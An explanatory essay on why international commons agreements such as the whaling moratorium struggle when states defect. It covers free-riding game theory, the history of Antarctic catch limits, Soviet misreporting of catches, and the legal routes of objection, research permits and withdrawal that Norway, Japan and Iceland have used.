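# Why international commons agreements such as the whaling moratorium struggle when a few states defect

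## Why does a state gain when only the others hold back?

Governments regulate whaling through the International Whaling Commission, under a treaty that fifteen of them signed in Washington in December 1946. In 1982 the commission's members voted for a moratorium, which set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. Most members have kept to it, but Norway, Iceland and Japan have each found ways to continue whaling despite it.

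States share whales, migrating tuna, enclosed seas and the ozone layer, but no single state owns them. To protect such a resource, states write a treaty in which each member agrees to catch, emit or use less than it otherwise would. Each member bears the full burden of its own restraint, while the benefit goes to everyone, including states that give up nothing. In terms of narrow self-interest, a government that wants plenty of whales therefore does best when all the other fleets stop hunting and its own continues.

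### A whale is two kinds of good

A commons is a resource that many can use and that each user depletes for the others. *Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), gives the standard example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money from its sale, a gain that Hardin scored as nearly +1. The extra overgrazing hurts every herdsman, so the owner's share of the damage is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons the same way, and they keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought the same thing was happening to the oceans, because governments still believed in the freedom of the seas while their fleets depleted one stock of fish or whales after another.

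The arithmetic needs a small correction, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes made in a footnote to *Social Dilemmas* (1980). If the total damage is exactly −1, the herdsman has only taken wealth from his neighbours, and the group has lost nothing. For the group to lose, the damage has to exceed his gain. Suppose a pasture can feed ten bulls up to 1,000 pounds each, but eleven bulls only up to 900. The herdsman who brings in the eleventh now owns two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds in total instead of one weighing 1,000, but the whole herd weighs 9,900 pounds instead of 10,000.

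A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sorted goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use leaves for others. It is hard to keep people from using either a commons or a public good, but only use of a commons leaves less for others. A fish that one boat lands is gone for every other boat, whereas any number of people can listen to a weather forecast without using it up.

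Whales are both a commons for whalers and a shared good for everyone who values them alive. A whale that one vessel takes is lost to the others, as Smith, Asche and colleagues point out in *Will a catch share for whales improve social welfare?* But any number of people can value the same living whale at once, and they all lose it when a whaler kills it. Some of them pay to see whales, and Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, cite an estimate of $2.1 billion a year in whale-watching revenue. A report by Syneca on the value of whales and dolphins also counts a "passive" value, the regret that people would feel at the animals' extinction even if they had no chance of ever seeing any.

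Whaling harms both rival whalers and people who never hunt. The market price of whale meat is therefore a poor guide to what a whale is worth, because it reflects only what buyers will pay for the carcass. The value of the living animal is the sum of its value to everyone who cares about it, most of whom pay nothing. Economists call this free riding, in which a person or state enjoys a good and leaves others to provide it.

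### Ten states and one whale stock

Suppose ten states share a whale stock and care about it equally. Each must choose whether to restrain its whalers. A state that does so loses 3.5 units through lost catch, idle ships and angry fishing towns. Its restraint also leaves more whales in the sea, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states, including itself. The figures are made up, but the conclusions depend only on the loss being more than the 1 unit the state gets back and less than the 10 units its restraint creates for the whole group.

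A state that restrains itself gets a payoff equal to the number of restraining states minus 3.5, while a state that does not, called a defector, gets the full number.

| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each defector gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

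Each government must choose without knowing what the other nine will do. If all nine hold back, it gets 6.5 by joining them and 9 by defecting. If six hold back, it gets 3.5 by joining and 6 by defecting. If none do, it gets −2.5 by holding back alone and 0 by defecting. Defecting leaves it better off by 2.5 whatever the others do, because a state that holds back gives up 3.5 and gets only 1 of it back.

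When one state defects, it gains an extra 2.5 while the other nine lose 1 each, so the joint gain falls by 6.5. It falls by another 6.5 with each further defector until nothing is left. This can happen even if no government is greedy or short-sighted. All ten may sincerely prefer the top row of the table to the bottom one and still end up in the bottom one, because each made the choice that was best for itself.

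When only three states hold back, each ends up at −0.5, worse off than without a treaty. This makes it hard for a few countries to lead the way. The group as a whole is 19.5 better off, but the seven states that did nothing gain slightly more than that total. If a fourth state joins, those holding back come out ahead, though the six defectors still do far better. The table doesn't show how many states would stay in such a treaty, because that depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves.

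### A prisoner's dilemma with many players

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested partners whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Dawes defined the many-player version by two conditions. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

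An important quantity for treaties is k, which the economist Thomas Schelling defined in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) as the size of the smallest group that gains by restraint even when everyone outside it defects. In the ten-state example, k is 4. Schelling also asked how k changes as the number of players grows, and whaling was one of his two contrasting cases.

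If a few shipowners can split the cost of a lighthouse and each still gain overall, it makes no difference to them how many others use it for free. Similarly, in the ten-state example, adding twenty more states that do nothing still leaves four restrainers with 0.5 each. But whalers who ration their catch are affected by how many others don't. Schelling observed that if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint, because the other ships take the whales it was supposed to save. He added that when the number of hunters is fixed, staying outside the scheme becomes more rewarding as more of the others hold back, since they leave more whales to catch.

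A whale stock is both a public good and a commons, so the table is too favorable to treaties. It assumes that the reward for defecting stays at 2.5 and that defectors never catch the whales members spare. Where defectors respond to members' restraint by catching more, members are worse off than the table shows.

Many international problems are easier than this because they are coordination games, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Once all of a state's neighbours have put their clocks forward for the summer, it gains nothing by keeping the old time. Such an arrangement can fail at the start if everyone waits for somebody else to switch, but Schelling thought communication alone might fix this, because people who expect each other to make the better choice have no reason to do otherwise. In the ten-state example, even if perfect communication made the tenth government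 certain that the other nine would hold back, it would still gain 2.5 by defecting.

Many problems in world politics are coordination games, in which states cooperate fairly easily. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that migratory fish, the ozone layer and the climate are not among them, and that treaties struggle with these problems. He thinks some scholars make a routine mistake when they conclude from the easy cases that cooperation between states is not so hard. He also warns against studying the dilemma with only two players, as textbooks often do. Two players can each respond directly to the other's defection, but with three or more it may be impossible to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation and that the members would actually enforce.

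### Nobody to make them do it

Within a country, a government can solve this kind of dilemma. It can ration the pasture, tax the animals or divide the land into private fields, and its courts and police can enforce its decision. Hardin proposed private property and coercive law as remedies.

States have no authority above them that can force them to cooperate. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith, but it creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. Barrett notes that the International Court of Justice can put pressure on a government to honour its commitments, but that no institution has the power to compel it for the good of all.

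The preamble to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) refers to safeguarding whale stocks for future generations, but Article IX leaves each government to prosecute and punish its own whalers. Under Article XI, any government can withdraw on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January of that year.

Governments have occasionally avoided this problem by bringing a shared resource under national control. Iceland extended its fishing limits from four miles to twelve in 1958, to fifty in 1972 and to two hundred in 1975. Other states eventually accepted the claim, and Iceland could then keep foreign boats out and manage its fishery better. Two-hundred-mile zones have since put most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. They do much less for migratory animals, because a state that spares a whale in its own waters has no say over what happens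 to it elsewhere.

### Three ways to defect

A state can end up in the defector's column of the table in three ways, which give it the same payoff but different legal positions.

A state can cheat by staying in the treaty, accepting the rule and breaking it. Of the three ways to defect, only this one violates the treaty. A state can also remain a member and opt out lawfully. Article V of the whaling convention gives a government ninety days to object to a new rule, and the rule then does not bind that government unless it withdraws the objection. Norway has hunted on this basis, and the convention offers other lawful exits. Finally, a state can be an outsider, either because it never joined or because it left. Japan withdrew from the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. According to the Tokyo Foundation, the moratorium no longer binds Japan, although the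 Japanese government confines the hunt to its own two-hundred-mile zone.

Cheating is probably the least of the three problems. States have a very good record of keeping the treaties they sign. Barrett suggests this may be because governments sign only what they would have been willing to do anyway, or water down the obligations until nobody has a reason to break them. A government that dislikes a rule also has little need to cheat if it can leave. Free riding can persist even when every state with a stake is a member and complies, because the members may have agreed to a treaty in which each of them does too little.

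Not every defector is a free rider. The ten states in the example all value living whales equally, so a defector among them benefits from the others' restraint. Suppose instead that one of the ten places no value on living whales. It would lose 3.5 by holding back and gain nothing in return. It also gains nothing when the other nine hold back, so it isn't free riding. Those nine states still lose 1 each from its whaling. Barrett argues that threatening such a country with sanctions might well change its behaviour but would not necessarily be fair, and that this is one reason treaties that carry threats often need to offer payments as well. In the example, any payment above 3.5 and below 9 would leave all ten better off than if the indifferent state kept whaling.

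## Why could the whaling states not limit their own catch before 1982?

Before the moratorium, most of the states that bargained over whales also hunted them. The political scientist Steinar Andresen, in *The Volatile Nature of the International Whaling Commission*, describes the early commission as a "whalers' club". These states all stood to lose if the whales ran out, but that shared interest was not enough to make them keep limiting their catch.

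### The companies tried first

In the mid-1920s Norwegian whalers began to use factory ships with a stern ramp, which let crews haul whales aboard in the open ocean without needing a shore station. The Antarctic catch rose from about 14,000 whales in 1927–28 to more than 40,000 in 1930–31, and the price of whale oil dropped sharply. These figures come from *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* by Sidney Holt, a biologist who helped make the whaling commission's first formal stock assessments in the 1960s.

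Governments drew up a convention in Geneva in 1931. It protected right whales, calves and nursing mothers, but it gave governments no power to cap the catch, and it could not take effect until Britain ratified it in October 1934. The whaling companies acted sooner, agreeing in June 1932 on a total catch for the coming season. They gave each expedition a quota that it could sell, so that owners of newer ships could buy the quotas of older ones. This agreement and a second one in 1933 cut the catch by about a third from its peak.

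The companies mainly wanted a better price for whale oil. Some people at the time believed the reduced catch was also sustainable, which Holt says was quite wrong. Unilever, a large producer and the leading firm in the oil market, broke with the other companies over the second agreement. Output still stayed fairly steady until 1937, when Germany and Japan began whaling in the Antarctic on a large scale. They were outside the cartel and free to hunt the whales its members had left.

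Governments met again in London in June 1937 and agreed on a shorter season and minimum lengths for whales caught, but not on a limit on the total catch. The following season, the fleets killed 46,039 whales, the largest Antarctic catch of any season up to 1960 (Committee for Whaling Statistics, *International Whaling Statistics XLVI*, 1961).

### One ceiling for every fleet

The stated aim of the 1946 convention was to conserve whale stocks and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". It allowed members to limit the total catch, but Article V forbade dividing that catch among nations, because the drafters did not want the established whaling countries to monopolise it.

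The members set the catch limit in blue whale units, a measure that came from the whaling companies' bargaining in the 1930s. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because those numbers of whales gave roughly the same amount of oil. Through the 1950s the Antarctic limit was around 15,000 units a season for all factory fleets combined.

Each government reported its fleets' catch to a bureau in Norway every week, and every day once the total came near the ceiling. The bureau then worked out the date the fleets would reach the ceiling and gave at least four days' notice. After midnight on that date, no factory fleet could lawfully kill any more baleen whales, the group that includes all the species in the unit.

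Suppose that twenty fleets shared a ceiling of 15,000 units and one captain decided to spare 100 units' worth of whales for the future. The season would stay open a little longer, and the other nineteen fleets would kill those whales. A state that held back in the ten-state example left more whales in the sea, but under this rule it left no more, provided that the others could fill the ceiling without it. A captain could raise his catch only by killing faster than his rivals, which meant more boats and stronger engines. The biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham report in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that members of the commission called the result the "Whaling Olympics".

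| Season | Catcher boats | Days of whaling | Blue whales killed | Fin whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–31 | 205 | – | 28,325 | 8,601 |
| 1936–37 | 184 | 90 | 14,183 | 13,302 |
| 1946–47 | 129 | 121 | 8,865 | 12,877 |
| 1950–51 | 239 | 78 | 6,966 | 17,474 |
| 1955–56 | 257 | 58 | 1,611 | 25,289 |
| 1959–60 | 220 | 102 | 1,230 | 26,415 |

Between 1946–47 and 1955–56, the factory fleets in the Antarctic doubled their number of boats, and the season halved. About half of the lost days came from a later opening date, and the rest from the fleets reaching the catch ceiling a month sooner. Total whale oil hardly changed, at 1.73 million barrels in 1946–47 and 1.80 million in 1955–56, so the average boat brought in about half as much. These figures come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics, which relied on what governments reported.

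The unit also encouraged gunners to hunt the largest whales. A gunner racing against a closing date could fill a unit with one blue whale but needed six sei whales to fill one. Because the ceiling covered all species together, it never forced anyone to stop hunting the scarcest one. From 1956 the commission delayed the opening of the blue whale season to 1 February, but the fleets still killed more than a thousand blue whales a year. As blue whales ran out, the fleets filled the ceiling with fin whales, and the total number of units hardly changed while one species after another declined.

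### Fighting over shares

The commission's scientists noticed that whale stocks were declining, and in 1954 they recommended lowering the catch ceiling from 15,500 units to 14,500. The members would not agree even to a cut of 500. They accepted 15,000 a year later, but several whaling nations strongly opposed a further cut. Dutch scientists rejected every assessment that showed a decline, and in 1958 the Dutch commissioner proposed raising the ceiling to 16,000. The lack of research made this resistance easier. The fisheries scientist John Gulland recalled that in 1955 almost nobody was doing quantitative studies of whale stocks.

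At the 1958 meeting, the members voted to keep the catch limit at 14,500 for the coming season. Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union then lodged objections. The limit took effect for the other members on 29 January 1959, but only the five objectors had factory fleets in the Antarctic, so it restricted none of the countries that could have exceeded it.

The same five states had begun to negotiate national shares in 1958, and they did so outside the commission because of Article V. Fixed shares would have ended the race, since a fleet that slowed down would no longer lose whales to its rivals. The Soviet Union, which had just announced a large expansion, quickly got 20% in return for promising to add no more than three fleets in seven years. The other four spent three years arguing over the remaining 80%.

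Some states used withdrawal from the whaling convention as a bargaining tool. According to the official Dutch treaty record, the Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst, met Reglement* (1959), Norway gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1958 and the Netherlands two days later. Each offered to cancel if the five states could settle their dispute in time. Japan gave notice in February 1959 but took it back on 29 June, one day before the withdrawals took effect. The treaty record shows that only Norway and the Netherlands left, although Ivashchenko and Clapham also count Japan.

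Outside the convention, Norway set its own limit at 5,800 units, equal to its previous catch, and the Dutch company said it would stop at 1,200. Japan and Britain, still members, volunteered limits of about 5,000 and 2,500. These limits totalled about 14,500, not counting the Soviet fleets. The commission kept the general ceiling at 15,000 and opened the season ten days earlier, although most of its scientists were calling for drastic cuts. The remaining members had little to gain from a lower ceiling, which would have restricted only them and given Norway and the Netherlands another reason not to return.

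The fleets took 15,511.7 units in 102 days in 1959–60. The season before, they had taken about 210 fewer units in 69 days.

In 1962 the five states finally agreed on shares of the quota: 33% for Japan, 32% for Norway, 20% for the Soviet Union, 9% for Britain and 6% for the Netherlands. The talks had stalled at one point because the Dutch wanted a bonus of 90 units and the others offered 80. The Dutch share came to 900 units, but their one fleet had caught only 615 the season before and took 457 the season after. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen concluded that the Dutch wanted no agreement at all, so that their company could keep hunting without a limit for as many seasons as possible.

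Scholars disagree about which state was most to blame. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992) cites one account that blames mainly the Dutch and Norwegians, another that blames the Japanese and Soviets, and a third that blames the Soviets. Perhaps the accounts differ because each of these states held out at some point when delay suited it.

### The second logbook

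Soviet whalers kept two sets of records, a false one for the commission and a true one for Moscow. The secret reports became available after the Cold War, and researchers have used them to reconstruct the real catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, a fully protected species, but reported 4.

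The fleets did this to meet production targets, which planners set without regard to how many whales were left. Crews who met their targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and the planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. When the biologist Yuri Mikhalev, who had sailed with the fleet, warned the fisheries minister that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, the minister answered, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" Clapham and Ivashchenko report this exchange in *A Whale of a Deception*, based on an interview with Mikhalev.

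The agreement on shares did little to restrain Soviet whalers. In 1962–63, its first season, they took almost 34% of the Antarctic catch instead of their agreed 20%. In 1966–67 the Soviet Union had a share of 1,067 units for three fleets, and one fleet alone took 1,018.

In the mid-1950s, Soviet delegates argued for lower catch limits and criticised the countries that objected. Norwegian whalers worked out the reason at a meeting in 1960. A country that ignores a limit can safely vote for it, because the limit restrains only its competitors.

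The rules made cheating easy. Each government appointed and paid the inspectors on its own ships, and on one Soviet fleet the inspector was the captain's son. Governments had no procedure for reporting one another's violations. Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japanese help, delayed the scheme until 1972. Japanese observers then sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones, and some illegal catches continued with the observers' knowledge.

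There had been clues that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catch. Scientists tracked whales by firing numbered metal tags into them, and in 1962 the Soviet Union returned two tags that it said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Records showed that both had been fired into humpbacks. Holt and his fellow assessors found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out of their analysis, but no government made a formal accusation. The Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, so the threat of exit that kept catch limits high also deterred accusations of cheating.

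Japan, like the Soviet Union, appears to have falsified its catch data. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared the lengths of female sperm whales that the two countries killed in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969, when the legal minimum was 11.6 metres. Japan reported that 97.3% of its females were long enough. In the true Soviet records the figure was 6.6%, even though Soviet crews were looking for the largest animals they could find. The gap narrowed after observers came aboard, which is strong evidence that Japanese fleets had falsified lengths. This evidence does not show that they left whales out of their reports on the Soviet scale.

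Barrett argues that states have a good record of keeping treaties, but that record includes only the breaches that other states find out about. The cheating also harmed some species much more than others. In two seasons, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 whales from the humpback population of eastern Australia and New Zealand, and the shore stations in both countries had to close for lack of whales. Cheating does not explain the loss of the fin whales, however. Soviet fleets reported more fin whales than they killed, and in the late 1950s the recorded Antarctic catch of the species was more than 27,000 a year, nearly all of it within the rules.

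### Cuts after the whalers had gone

After Holt and two other independent scientists assessed the stocks, the catch limit fell quickly, to 4,500 units in 1965–66 and 3,200 two years later. From 1966 the commission's policy was to keep the catch below what the fin and sei whales could replace, according to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (1969).

By the 1968–69 season, fewer states had to agree on catch limits. Japan had bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets, largely for the quota shares that came with them, and Britain and the Netherlands no longer held shares. Norway had a share of 731 blue whale units that season but sent no fleet.

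The blue whale unit (BWU) lasted a little longer. Members began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956, but Norway and the Netherlands opposed them. The commission adopted them for the North Pacific in 1971 and for the Antarctic in 1972, when, as Holt put it, "there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean". A stricter policy followed in the mid-1970s, and by 1980 the commission had banned the killing of most species of baleen whale (Clark and Lamberson, 1982, *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling*).

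### Would a single owner have spared the whales?

The commons problem may not fully explain why the whaling states failed to limit their catch. Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in 1973 that a single owner with no rivals might also run down a stock that grows slowly.

An owner who cares only about money treats a living whale as an investment whose return is the growth of the herd. Between 1950 and 1963, a blue whale processed for both meat and oil earned about $11,250 on average. At 10% interest, that money earns $1,125 a year. If the herd grows by at most 5% a year, the same whale left in the sea adds less than $563 worth of new whales a year. The owner therefore makes more by selling the whale, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

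The standard model makes this more exact. Let *x* be the number of whales, *K* the number in an unhunted sea and *r* the fastest rate at which the stock can grow, so that it adds *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) whales a year. If each whale costs the same to catch however few are left, the owner does best by keeping the stock at the size where one more whale would add growth equal to the interest rate *i*:

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) = *i*

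With illustrative values of 100,000 whales for *K* and 5% a year for *r*, an owner facing no interest would keep 50,000 whales, which gives the largest sustainable catch, 1,250 a year. At 3% interest, the owner would keep 20,000 whales and catch 800 a year. At 5% or more, the owner would keep none.

Rare whales take longer to find, which protects them to some extent. Clark found that a profit-seeking owner would still hunt the stock to extinction if the interest rate was more than twice *r*, the stock's maximum growth rate, and even the last whales sold for more than they cost to catch. The second condition is easier to meet when several species share a sea, because a fleet that has gone south for fin whales can kill a passing blue whale at little extra cost.

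The growth of the fleets is better evidence that the states were caught in a prisoner's dilemma than the fall in whale numbers, which is not proof by itself. A sole owner who wanted to turn whales into money might have killed just as many, but he would have had no reason to pay for twice as many boats to bring in the same oil. Competition caused that waste, but it is harder to say how much of the depletion came from competition and how much from impatience for profit. The two probably reinforced each other, since a whaler who expects his rivals to take the whales next year has more reason to take them now.

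Waiting also made the problem worse. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, the economist Maureen Cropper (1988) showed that if a species needs some minimum number to survive, an owner who starts with a small enough stock will profit most by driving it to extinction, whatever the interest rate. An owner who acquired the blue whale stock in the 1960s could have had less reason to spare it than one who acquired it in 1930.

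These calculations leave out what living whales are worth to people who never hunt them. An owner who could charge those people would keep more whales alive.

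## How can a state go on whaling lawfully under a worldwide ban?

The members that voted for the moratorium in 1982 could not impose it on those that voted against it. The 1946 convention lets a government refuse a new rule, issue its own permits for scientific whaling, or leave. Iceland used a fourth way, leaving and then rejoining on different terms, though some members still dispute its right to do so.

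### How the ban passed

The convention's catch limits are in an attached document, the Schedule, rather than in its articles, and the commission can amend the Schedule. Under Article III of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law edition), each member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the members voting.

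Any government can join the convention, whether or not its country hunts whales, by writing to the United States, which keeps the treaty's records. Several countries with no commercial whaling fleet joined shortly before the moratorium vote. According to the *Status of Whaling Convention*, the official list of members, Oman joined in 1980, and Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed in 1981. All three voted for the moratorium.

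The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. The legal scholar David Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, lists the seven opponents as Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union. Abstentions did not count, so the ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Without the three newcomers the vote would have been 22 to 7, still just enough, but the loss of two more votes in favour would have defeated it.

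The members wrote the moratorium into the Schedule as paragraph 10(e). They also agreed to keep the rule under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" (International Whaling Commission, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule*, 2018). According to the commission's own history, *The 'moratorium'*, members agreed to the pause mainly because they could not agree on catch limits while the science was uncertain, and because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

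The promised review committed members only to consider changing the moratorium, and it set no date for the ban to lapse. Lifting the ban therefore takes another three-quarters majority, as Caron points out. The commission had 89 members in 2026, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the moratorium in place.

At the commission's meeting in Hobart that autumn, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution that offered a way to resume commercial whaling. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day. Two of the sponsors, Saint Lucia and Antigua and Barbuda, had voted for the moratorium in 1982.

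| Exit from the moratorium | Article of the convention | States that have used it | Commercial or research whaling under it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | V | Japan, Norway, Peru, Soviet Union | Norway |
| Special permit | VIII | Japan, Norway, Iceland | None |
| Rejoining with a reservation | None | Iceland | Iceland |
| Withdrawal | XI | Canada, Iceland, Japan | Japan |

### Objecting in time

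When the commission changes the Schedule, it notifies every member, and the change takes effect ninety days later unless a member objects. One objection postpones the change for everyone by another ninety days. Other members can object until that period ends or until thirty days after the last objection received during it, whichever is later. The change then binds every member except those that objected.

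The extra time to object protects a member from being the only one to accept a limit that its rivals have refused. It also makes it easy for one objection to lead to others. In 1958, all five states with factory fleets in the Antarctic eventually objected to the same catch limit.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, which took effect for the other members on 3 February 1983. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against the ban but did not object by the deadline, so it bound them. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Japan withdrew its own in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, under pressure from the United States, which had threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Article V has no procedure for renewing an objection, so Japan could not reinstate its objection later. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has never withdrawn it,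 although it no longer hunts whales commercially.

To continue whaling lawfully, Norway had to object both to the moratorium and to the commission's classification of northeastern Atlantic minke whales as a "Protection Stock", a category in which the Schedule forbids commercial whaling with or without a moratorium. The classification took effect for all other members in January 1986. Norwegian whalers resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and their government sets the quotas. In 2001 the commission passed a resolution urging Norway to reconsider, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001), but such resolutions are not binding.

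### Permits for research

Article VIII allows any member to issue special permits to its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". The government decides how many whales they may kill, and the convention's other rules do not apply to the hunt. The whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they can lawfully sell the meat. The commission's Scientific Committee reviews each proposal in advance but cannot reject it.

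Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA, in the season after it agreed to drop its objection to the moratorium. Japan first planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales and cut the number of minkes to 300, but raised that to about 400 from 1995–96. The fleet killed more than 6,700 minkes over eighteen years. In November 2005 Japan replaced the programme with JARPA II, which had annual targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, and no end date.

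### Australia takes Japan to court

In May 2010 Australia sued Japan over JARPA II at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Both had accepted it in general terms, but Australia had excluded disputes connected with maritime boundaries, and Japan argued that this exclusion covered the case. The judges unanimously rejected that argument because the two countries had no overlapping claims to the waters where the fleet hunted.

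The judges mainly had to decide whether Japan had issued the permits "for purposes of scientific research". If so, Article VIII exempted the hunt from the moratorium, regardless of their views on whaling. Otherwise the moratorium applied, because Japan had withdrawn its objection to it.

Australia asked the court to adopt a definition of research with four requirements. A programme would have to pursue achievable objectives that mattered for conserving or managing whales, kill whales only where no other method would work, undergo peer review and avoid harming the stock. The judges thought this described what one of Australia's expert witnesses regarded as good science, not what the convention required. They declined to define research themselves, but they also refused to leave the matter to the government that issues the permit.

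The International Court of Justice applied a two-part test, set out in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the summary of its judgment. The judges asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether, in killing whales, its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated objectives. Officials' private motives did not matter. Selling the meat did not in itself disqualify a programme, but a government could not fund a programme by having more whales killed than the research reasonably required.

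JARPA II passed the first part because the judges accepted that its activities were broadly scientific and that researchers could not get some of the data without killing whales. It failed the second part because of the number of whales it planned to kill. Japan had roughly doubled the minke target and added two species, although the objectives overlapped heavily with those of the earlier programme. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information it wanted. The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace part of the catch.

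The catches made the targets harder to defend. The fleet killed 853 minkes in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet Japan never revised the plan. Japan told the court that it could still get meaningful results from these smaller catches, which raised the question of why it needed 850 minkes. After killing about 3,600 minkes, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither dealt with the programme's objectives.

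On 31 March 2014, the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII. It held that the commission's bans on commercial whaling cover all whaling except genuine research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so Japan had broken the moratorium. By taking fin whales, Japan had also broken a separate ban on factory ships and the rules of the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, an area around Antarctica that the commission closed to commercial whaling in 1994. The sanctuary rule did not bind Japan on minke whales, because Japan had objected to that part in time.

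The Japanese judge Hisashi Owada, one of the four dissenters, traced the dispute to the question of whether the convention's meaning should change as the world's attitude to whales changes. He favoured the view that it remains what it was in 1946, an agreement for conserving and managing a resource that people use.

The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked it to bar Japan from issuing any future permits that were not for research. The judges thought this unnecessary because the convention already imposed that duty, and said they expected Japan to take their reasoning into account. Article VIII was unchanged, so Japan could hunt under permits for a new programme. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), an American campaign group, reported that Japan was still whaling in the Antarctic and the North Pacific in 2018 and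 describing the hunts as research.

The case shows how far a court can limit exceptions to the ban. Australia won because Article VIII requires a research purpose, which judges could test. Article V sets no such condition for objections, and Norway does not have to give a reason for keeping its objection.

### Leaving and coming back

Iceland missed its chance to object in 1983 and left the convention on 30 June 1992. In June 2001 it applied to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), the moratorium. A reservation is a condition that a state attaches when it joins a treaty, exempting it from part of the rules. The convention has no article on reservations, so the members had to settle whether this was allowed and who had the authority to decide.

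In 2001, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 19 to 18 that the commission could rule on Iceland's reservation to the moratorium. They then rejected the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions, while sixteen members refused to take part because they thought the vote illegal. The chairman let Iceland stay only as an observer. In a press release, *Fréttatilkynning frá sendinefnd Íslands* (2001), Iceland's government called the decision invalid and said the country would go on taking part as a full member. A year later, members voted 25 to 20 to keep Iceland as an observer, and its delegation walked out.

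In October 2002 Iceland tried again with a softer reservation. It promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or afterwards while members were making progress on the Revised Management Scheme, a planned system of catch limits and inspection. That second promise would lapse if members completed the scheme but failed to lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. Four days after Iceland submitted these terms, a special meeting in Cambridge voted 19 to 18 to accept it as a member (International Whaling Commission, 2002).

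Nineteen members then lodged formal objections to Iceland's reservation, according to the treaty record of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*. Portugal argued that Iceland had been a member in 1982 and could have objected to the moratorium within ninety days, so it was using a reservation to recover a right that it had let lapse. Several others argued that the moratorium was so central that a state could not reject it and still accept the purpose of the treaty. In Greenpeace's *We want to be part of your club*, Richard Page worried about the precedent and asked what would stop other countries from leaving and rejoining without the rules they disliked.

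The objecting governments disagreed about the legal effect of their objections. Italy and Mexico said they did not regard Iceland as a party to the convention, and New Zealand said the convention was not in force between itself and Iceland. Australia, Germany, the United States and others objected but accepted that it was in force between them and Iceland. Sweden declared that the whole convention, including the moratorium, applied to Iceland.

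In reply to Sweden, Iceland cited a rule from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. When a state objects to a reservation but accepts the treaty as in force with the reserving state, the disputed provisions do not apply between the two. On that reading, Sweden's objection left Iceland exempt from the rule Sweden wanted it to follow. New Zealand's approach did not bind Iceland either, since it left no treaty between them to enforce. Norway argued that the commission's vote in Cambridge had settled the matter for every member and that the objections had no legal effect.

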